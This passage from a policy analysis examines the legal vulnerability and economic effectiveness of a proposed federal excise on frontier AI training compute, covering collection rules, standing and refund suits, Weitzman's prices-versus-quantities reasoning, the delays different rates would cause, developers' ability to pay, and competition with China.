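The rule would probably survive under either appeals court's reasoning, because a developer that pays may train. But the Fifth Circuit also seemed to approve a broader argument that Congress cannot restrict what people do before a tax applies. The government warned in its rehearing petition that this argument would threaten licensing too. The argument would also be a problem for the example excise, because the first 10^26 operations of every run are untaxed and a rule against starting a run would block them.

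Congress can largely avoid this problem by letting every run start and requiring payment only when it reaches the threshold. The developer would then pay for each further 100 units before using them. At the middle rate, each payment would be $140 million. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example complete 100 units in about 29 days, so a developer using them would pay about once a month. A run of 10^27 operations would require nine payments.

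Paying in stages is also fairer, because developers often stop a run early or extend it. If a developer paid $1.26 billion in advance and stopped at 8 × 10^26 operations, the government would owe it a refund of $280 million. Borrowing the $1.26 billion for the 290-day run would cost about $80 million at 8% interest. At the highest rate, the developer would have to pay $12.6 billion before it had a model to sell, and it could more easily argue that the rule left it no real choice.

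A bond, meaning a promise by an insurer or bank to pay if the developer doesn't, would tie up less money. Distillers already have to provide one in many cases. But Congress should let developers pay in cash instead, in case nobody will insure a tax bill of several billion dollars.

### Confining large runs to registered sites

A rule that large runs may take place only at registered sites could, at its mildest, require a data center to give the IRS its address, its number of chips and a contact. A stricter version could also require meters and records that auditors can check. Either should be acceptable if any site that meets the requirements can register, because Jones accepted similar licensing.

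The rule becomes much more like the home distilling ban if some sites can never qualify. Congress might, for example, limit large training runs to a fixed list of ten data centers, or exclude any data center that also serves customers. The second restriction would make it harder to pass off training as customer use, and it resembles the rule against stills on premises with other businesses. But developers routinely train models and serve customers in the same data centers, so the restriction could force them to build new ones.

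The Supreme Court's decision could affect these rules as follows, if the taxing power is their only basis:

| Ruling in *McNutt* | Payment before a run starts | Sites that anyone can register | Fixed list of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government wins because any reasonable collection rule is allowed | Valid | Valid | Probably valid |
| Government wins because of liquor's history of evasion | Probably valid | Valid | Doubtful |
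| Challengers win because the ban removes the choice to pay | Probably valid | Probably valid | Probably invalid |
| Challengers win because Congress can't restrict conduct before a tax applies | Probably invalid | Doubtful | Invalid |

The last ruling is the least likely because it would endanger many ordinary alcohol and tobacco rules. The middle two are more plausible, and a fixed list would be legally vulnerable under both.

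Even if the government wins, the ruling might do little to support a fixed list, because there is no history of anyone evading a federal tax on AI training. Congress banned home stills only after trying for decades to collect the liquor tax, and both Kethledge and the government rely on that history. Large data centers are also much harder to hide than stills. A developer that spreads a training run across dozens of small sites is more like a home distiller, but Congress would still need evidence that developers were doing this. Congress should begin with open registration and consider restricting locations only if audits find that developers are hiding runs.

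If the commerce power covers training, Congress could also base the site rule on it. The Congressional Research Service similarly suggests defending the home distilling ban as part of a broader scheme for regulating the alcohol market.

### Self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from forcing people to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case, which has undermined several taxes on illegal activities. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), a man had failed to register and pay a $50 yearly tax on taking bets. Gambling was a crime in nearly every state, and tax officials had to give any state prosecutor who asked the names of people who had paid. The Supreme Court held that the government could not punish him for refusing to identify himself as a criminal, although it did not strike down the tax.

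On the same day, in *Haynes v. United States*, the Court overturned a conviction for possessing an unregistered short-barreled shotgun. The registration rule applied mainly to people who had obtained their weapons illegally, so registering meant admitting a crime. Congress then barred prosecutors from using registration information against people for past or current offenses, and the Court upheld the revised law in 1971.

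AI companies could not use this defense because corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. The Court established this in 1906, reasoning that the government creates corporations and may examine how they use their powers. Executives can't refuse to produce a company's records on the ground that the records would incriminate them. The Court applied this rule in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) even to a man who was the only shareholder of his company. An executive can still refuse to testify about his own conduct, but the company must then find someone else to complete its tax return.

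The privilege against self-incrimination would matter only if an individual developed a large model without a company. Even then, reporting a training run would not mean admitting a crime as long as training was legal. If a state or Congress banned large runs and left the tax in place, an individual might have a defense like Marchetti's. Congress could remove that defense by limiting how prosecutors use tax returns, as it did for firearms.

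### When developers can sue before paying

The Anti-Injunction Act bars lawsuits meant to stop the government from assessing or collecting a tax, so people must pay the tax before challenging it in court. A related law stops courts from declaring a federal tax invalid in advance.

If Congress calls the example excise a tax, the Anti-Injunction Act will normally require developers to pay it before they can challenge it in court. In *NFIB*, the charge on uninsured people was a tax under the Constitution but not under the Act, because Congress had called it a penalty. The Court could therefore decide the case in 2012, two years before anyone owed the charge.

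That would be true even if the excise were really a penalty. On the day it struck down the child labor tax in 1922, the Supreme Court also decided *Bailey v. George*, in which another employer had sued to stop officials from collecting the same tax. The employer lost because it had not first paid the tax and then sought a refund. The tax had been in effect since 1919, so an unconstitutional tax can affect companies for years before a court strikes it down. That delay would be useful to sponsors who want to slow AI.

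The exceptions are narrow. Under *Enochs v. Williams Packing* (1962), a court can block a tax in advance only if the government clearly has no chance of winning and the taxpayer would suffer harm that a refund could not repair. The company in that case said the tax would ruin it, but the Court held that ruin alone was not enough to block collection.

Reporting rules are easier to challenge than the tax itself. In *CIC Services v. IRS* (2021), an adviser sued over an IRS notice that made it report certain insurance arrangements. Breaking the rule could lead to a civil penalty that counts as a tax, so the government said the adviser should break the rule, pay the penalty and sue for a refund. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. The adviser was objecting to the burden of reporting, not to a tax, and breaking the rule could also mean up to a year in prison.

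A cloud company could therefore probably sue at once over its duty to report customers. Developers would have a good argument too, although Justice Sotomayor noted in *CIC Services* that the answer might be different for taxpayers than for advisers. A rule requiring payment in advance is harder to classify, but a suit against it would probably be barred because the suit's purpose would be to delay collection.

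Anyone who sues early must also show a real threat of enforcement. The Tax Adviser lists four factors that the Sixth Circuit considers:

- past enforcement against the challenger or others
- warning letters to the challenger
- features of the law that make enforcement easier or more likely
- the government's refusal to promise that it won't enforce the law

A challenger does not need all four. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Sixth Circuit holds home distilling ban is constitutional*, the court held that Ream did not have to risk a felony conviction to have his case heard. A developer with chips, a planned run and a letter from the IRS would have a stronger case for standing than Ream, who had not yet bought a still.

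### Suing for a refund

A developer that has paid the tax must ask the IRS for a refund before suing to recover it. If the IRS refuses or does not answer within six months, the developer can sue in a federal district court or the Court of Federal Claims. Under *Flora v. United States* (1960), it generally has to pay the whole tax before suing, which at the highest rate is $12.6 billion for a training run of 10^27 operations.

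Courts make an exception for taxes that they can divide into separate transactions. Someone who owes an excise on 1,000 sales can often pay the tax on one sale and sue over that payment. A developer might argue that each unit of 10^24 operations is a separate transaction, so that it could pay the tax on one unit, $14 million at the highest rate, and challenge the whole bill. To prevent this, Congress should say clearly that the tax on a run is a single debt.

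A developer could also bring a cheaper test case by training a smaller model. A run of 1.01 × 10^26 operations costs about $141 million and has one taxable unit, so the tax at the highest rate would be $14 million, ignoring the possible lower band. That is only a tenth of the cost of the run, so a court might uphold it without deciding whether a much larger bill would be a penalty. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations would make a better test because it costs $280 million and the tax would be $1.4 billion, five times the cost of the run.

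If every developer stayed below the threshold, nobody would pay the tax, so nobody could sue for a refund, as with the Medicare drug excise. A developer could train without paying and raise the Constitution as a defense, as Doremus and Sonzinsky did, but its executives would risk prison if they lost. A rate high enough to stop all large runs could therefore remain in force for years without a court ruling on it, while cloud companies challenged the reporting rules.

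## Judging whether the tax would stop frontier training

Even if the courts upheld the example excise, it might not stop any developer from doing large training runs. Its effect depends on how much those runs are worth to developers, which Congress will not know when it sets the rate.

### Fixing the price or fixing the amount

Economists usually compare taxes with limits as Martin Weitzman did in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). He imagined a planner who wants some amount q of a good, with benefit B(q) and cost C(q). At the best amount, q*, one more unit adds as much benefit as cost:

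B′(q*) = C′(q*)

A planner who knows both curves can get the same result by ordering q* or by setting a price equal to that shared value and letting producers choose. For a harmful activity, the good being produced is restraint, just as Weitzman treats pollution control as the production of clean air. Here q would be the number of operations that developers give up, C the profit they lose, and B the harm avoided.

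A tax fixes the price of training, so a planner who is unsure about costs can't be certain how much training will happen. A cap fixes the amount instead and leaves the cost uncertain. For the five developers from earlier, a run of 10^27 operations is worth an extra $1 billion, $2 billion, $5 billion, $8 billion and $20 billion. At the highest example rate the tax is $12.6 billion, so one of them trains. If every gain turns out to be twice as large, two train. The developers that stop lose $16 billion in total in both cases. A cap at 10^26 operations stops all five in both cases, but their total loss is $36 billion in the first and $72 billion in the second.

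Weitzman's approximate rule for choosing is:

advantage of a price over a limit ≈ σ² × (C″ − |B″|) ÷ (2 × C″²)

σ² measures the planner's uncertainty about marginal cost, C″ is how steeply marginal cost rises, and |B″| is how steeply marginal benefit falls. A limit is better when |B″| is larger, meaning that a small shortfall in restraint does a lot of extra harm. His extreme example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering to pay for each flight would attract the cheapest planes, but too few might come. Ordering planes to fly would waste some money and get the right number.

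### Harms that jump and harms that grow

Calero applies this reasoning to AI. He prefers caps for misaligned models and catastrophic misuse, where a developer that goes slightly too far may cause a disaster, and taxes for harms that grow smoothly, such as social disruption. He thinks a tax meant to prevent runs above 10^27 operations would be very hard to set correctly, because a low rate might do little and a very high one would lose the advantages of a tax. But he also points out that Congress could badly damage the industry by setting a cap too low, whereas a tax gives Congress a better idea of the economic cost.

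This counts against a prohibitive tax, since its sponsors mostly fear the harms for which Calero prefers caps. They could reply that nobody knows how much compute is dangerous. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to fall within any doubling of compute between 10^27 and 10^29 operations. Each of the roughly 6.6 doublings would then add about a 15% chance of disaster, so expected harm would grow smoothly even though the harm itself would be sudden. This is a fair point in theory, but a tax equal to 15% of the cost of a catastrophe would be more than any developer could pay.

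Calero also warns that a tax weakens as companies become willing to pay more, though he sees some benefit in this. While a limit holds, chips and training methods keep improving, which widens the gap between what developers are doing and what they could do. He calls this gap an overhang, and lifting the limit would cause a sudden jump in capability. A tax makes that jump smaller by letting some of the gains happen earlier.

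The tax could weaken quickly. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026). If the five developers' gains tripled every year, the highest rate would stop four of them in the first year, two in the second and one in the third. To keep stopping four, Congress would have to triple the rate each year, from $14 million per unit to $42 million and then $126 million. Growth may not continue at that pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, according to *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

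### How long the tax would delay a given scale

A developer that cannot afford a taxed run this year may be able to afford it next year. Suppose training budgets grow as they would have without the tax, and developers pay the tax out of those budgets. If training compute would otherwise grow g-fold a year, and the tax multiplies the cost of each operation by k, developers can buy only 1/k as much compute at any given time. They catch up with the scale they have lost when growth has multiplied their compute by k:

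delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g

A 100% tax doubles the cost, so k is 2, and a 1,000% tax multiplies it by 11, so k is 11. If g is 4.5, the delay is about 5.5 months for the 100% tax and 19 months for the 1,000% tax.

Current growth is slightly faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts it at 5 times a year since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6.

| Tax on each operation | Delay if g = 4 | Delay if g = 5 | Delay if g = 6 |
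|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 months | 0.7 months | 0.6 months |
| 100% | 6.0 months | 5.2 months | 4.6 months |
| 1,000% | 20.8 months | 17.9 months | 16.1 months |

The same tax causes a longer delay when growth is slower, and there are two reasons to expect growth to slow. First, developers have been making their training runs about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. If nothing replaced that source of growth, g would fall to about 3.6 and the highest tax rate would cause a delay of almost 23 months. Second, the leading companies have been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips, which Epoch AI says cannot go on for many years. The computing power of new chips sold grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year. If g fell to 2.5, the delay would be about 31 months.

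Such a delay may still come at the wrong time. Calero wants more time in what he calls critical windows, when models are close enough to a dangerous level for safety work to be most useful. A constant percentage tax delays every scale of training by the same amount, so developers pass through the window as quickly as before. To slow them within the window, Congress would have to keep raising the tax. If k doubled every year, compute would grow 2.5 times a year instead of 5, and the step from 10^27 to 10^28 operations would take about 30 months instead of 17.

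The example excise does this to a small extent without any action by Congress, because it charges a fixed dollar amount per unit while computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 each year and training costs grow by a factor of 3.5. If the tax were so large that chip prices hardly mattered, compute would grow only as fast as budgets, by a factor of 3.5 each year.

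### What the calculation leaves out

The first 10^26 operations are untaxed, so the highest rate multiplies the cost of a run of 10^27 operations by 10 instead of 11. That shortens the delay from 17.9 to 17.2 months. Cheaper chips lengthen the delay, because the tax stays the same while the rest of the cost falls. With both effects, the delay is about 21 or 22 months.

**Bigger budgets** are the most important omission. The whole research program behind the run costs about $14 billion in compute. At the middle rate, the developer could cover the $1.26 billion tax by cutting its experiments by a tenth, and still train on schedule. At the highest rate, the tax would nearly double the cost of the program, so the developer would need new money. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle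 to compute growth. But lenders who financed the tax would have nothing to claim if the developer failed, whereas lenders who finance a data center can claim the building and the chips.

The formula measures the delay in reaching a given amount of compute, not a given level of ability. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for the same ability by two-thirds each year, g is effectively 15, and the delay at the highest tax rate falls from 17.9 months to 10.6.

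Most of the research behind those methods would stay untaxed. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In that model, a developer that cut experiments by a tenth to pay the tax would slow its software progress by about 5%, while one that shrank its final run to 10^26 operations and used the spare compute for 10% more experiments would speed up its progress by about 4%. The exponents are rough guesses, but they support Tadepalli's conclusion that the evidence favors restricting research compute.

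**Income tax.** Companies can generally deduct an excise as a business cost. At the 21% corporate rate, deducting a $12.6 billion excise saves up to $2.6 billion, though a company with no profits has to wait to use the deduction. The deduction does not change which runs are worth doing, because the developer also pays income tax on the profit from the larger model. Congress could strengthen the tax without raising its rate by denying the deduction, as it did for the Medicare drug excise. A tax of about $4.4 million per unit would then stop a developer expecting to gain $5 billion, instead of $5.6 million. However, companies usually can't deduct fines either, so a challenger would cite the denial as a sign that the tax is a penalty.

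### What leading developers could pay in 2026

Anthropic's finances are unusually visible because it plans to sell shares. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. By October 31, its annualized revenue had reached about $81 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure.

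For a run of 10^27 operations, the three rates compare with these figures as follows:

| Tax on the run | Share of Anthropic's annualized revenue | Share of OpenAI's | Equivalent in Anthropic's compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $126 million | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1 day |
| $1.26 billion | 1.6% | 2.5% | 12 days |
| $12.6 billion | 16% | 25% | 115 days |

Either company would barely notice the lowest rate, and the middle rate would be an ordinary business expense. At the highest rate, Anthropic could pay the tax on one run from its reserves, but that tax would equal about 75% of its third-quarter revenue, and the company is roughly breaking even.

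There is some direct evidence that developers will pay more for compute when they need it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly costs included $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which costs "significantly more" than compute under long-term ones, according to the company's filing. The evidence is imperfect because some of that compute may have served customers and quickly earned back its cost. Still, a company that accepts an operating loss to get chips sooner would probably not give up a major training run over a 100% tax.

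The highest rate would be much harder to afford for the next generation of models. A training run of 10^28 operations has 9,900 taxable units, so the tax would be $138.6 billion, or 95% of Anthropic's reserves. At the current growth rate, training runs become ten times larger in about 17 months. A rate that looks affordable for today's largest models could therefore stop their successors, unless revenue grows as quickly.

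Large technology companies with profits from other businesses could pay the tax for longer than a startup could, so it might leave frontier training to a few of the richest companies. Calero usually considers it an advantage that a tax lets the most valuable activities continue, but not when the companies willing to pay most also bring the most risk. AI that speeds up AI research is one such case, because a developer that expects its next model to help build the one after it has an especially strong reason to pay. According to Rijo, Anthropic wrote in its filing that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

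### Moving abroad, and the effect on China

ITIF expects a compute tax to send investment abroad and says developers are already looking for sites in Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. It argues that the tax would weaken the United States while doing little to slow AI worldwide.

That is a good objection to a tax on American data centers, but a weaker one to the example excise, which also applies to American companies abroad and to foreign models used in the United States. A developer could avoid the excise only by moving the whole company and giving up American customers. Moving would also take time. Epoch AI estimates that very large data centers take about two years to build, though a company could rent existing ones sooner. The tax is more likely to lead founders to start the next frontier company in another country than to make an existing one move.

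China is a harder problem because its developers could train large models for other markets and never owe the tax. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods. An American slowdown would therefore also slow China somewhat, contrary to ITIF's argument.

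These judgments come from people who favor a slowdown, so they may be optimistic. Even if they are right, the 18-month delay at the highest rate would probably be longer than the American lead, though the five-month delay at the middle rate would be shorter. This comparison slightly understates the case for the tax, because American developers would keep improving their methods during the delay.

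AI Futures Project lists taxes as one option but prefers direct limits on how companies use their compute. For example, the government could require them to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research. That would be a drastic change for Anthropic, which spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Such a rule would restrict the experiments that the example excise leaves alone, and companies could not pay to avoid it.

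### The economists' objections

Gordon and Patel, writing for the Tax Policy Center, argue that an AI tax cannot both slow AI substantially and raise a lot of money. If companies cut back sharply, little is left to tax, and if they carry on as before, the tax has not slowed them. This is a serious objection for sponsors who promise both. But a tax meant to deter is supposed to shrink its own base, and it needs only enough revenue to remain defensible in court. The conflict is also weaker when a few companies each make one large decision. In the five-developer example, the highest rate stopped four runs and raised the most money.

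They also note that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient. This is a bigger problem for deterrence than for revenue, because a developer that learns to build the same model with a tenth of the operations escapes the tax and still has the model. When Congress taxed white phosphorus matches, manufacturers had a safer substitute, but a model trained with less compute could be just as dangerous as the one the tax was meant to prevent.

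ITIF is mainly concerned about productivity. It cites a Congressional Budget Office forecast that labor productivity will grow 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, down from rates that often exceeded 3% in the 1960s, and hopes AI will close the gap. Its examples, such as drug development and fraud detection, mostly involve the cost of using AI. The example excise would not raise the cost of serving another customer with an existing model, but it would delay better models. If the next generation of models would raise annual output by 0.5% in an economy of roughly $32 trillion, an 18-month delay would cost about $240 billion. Sponsors have to believe that the delay would prevent more harm than that.

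Albrecht relies on two standard results in tax theory. One, from Diamond and Mirrlees, is that governments should tax final products and not the inputs used to make them. The other, from Chamley and Judd, is that they should not tax capital. Computing is an input and data centers are capital, so he considers a compute tax about as bad as a tax can be. But he accepts that it would slow automation, and says it might be sensible for someone who wants less AI.

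Like Korinek and Lockwood's objection, these results are about raising money efficiently. For activities that harm other people, Albrecht uses Pigou's principle that the tax should equal the harm one more unit does to others. He suggests that computing may instead benefit others, because companies learn from each other and their purchases help make chips cheaper. In that case, he says, the government should subsidize it. He is skeptical of claims of either harm or benefit, since people can claim almost any side effect they like.

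Applying the principle to the three rates helps explain his skepticism. Suppose a run of 10^27 operations has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, or about $1.1 million for each of the 900 taxable units, which is close to the middle rate. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the right tax is about $11 million per unit, near the highest rate, and if it is 1 in 100,000, the right tax is about $110,000, near the lowest. Nobody can estimate the chance precisely enough to choose between the rates this way. But a high rate is reasonable on assumptions many people would accept, at least if money can measure the harm.

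### Choosing between a tax and a ban

A ban is more reliable than a tax for preventing anyone from training above a certain size. Someone might break a ban secretly, but a tax can fail even if every developer obeys the law, because developers can pay it and train anyway. A ban is also easier to check. Weitzman noted that a price works less well when it is cheap to test whether a level has been reached but expensive to measure the exact amount. An inspector enforcing a ban needs to know only whether a run passed 10^26 operations, while the IRS needs the full count. At the highest rate, a 5% error in counting a run of 10^27 operations would change the tax owed by $700 million. Congress could combine the two by taxing runs between 10^26 and 10^27 operations and using its commerce power to ban larger ones.

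A ban is legally safer if the commerce power covers frontier training, and a moderate tax is safer if it does not. Developers could usually challenge a ban before it took effect, but they would have to pay the tax before suing over it. However, a developer that paid $12.6 billion in tax and later won would get the money back and keep the model.

A later Congress could undo the tax more easily than a ban, because it could cut the rate to zero by simple majority through reconciliation, whereas repealing a ban would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. The tax would have some protection only if it raised revenue, since official estimators would then count its repeal as adding to the deficit. Repeal would also release the overhang quickly. Without a 1,000% tax, the same budget would buy up to 11 times as much training compute, not counting any improvement in methods.

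Choosing a tax over a ban also affects what other governments might do. AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American slowdown because China also wants AI development to be safe. A ban would give China a clear rule to match, such as no training runs above 10^26 operations. A tax would be harder to match because American companies that could afford it could still do the largest runs, so Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that it was a real limit. An agreement to impose equal taxes would also be weak, because a government that funded a developer could return the tax as a subsidy, leaving the developer with as much reason to train as before.
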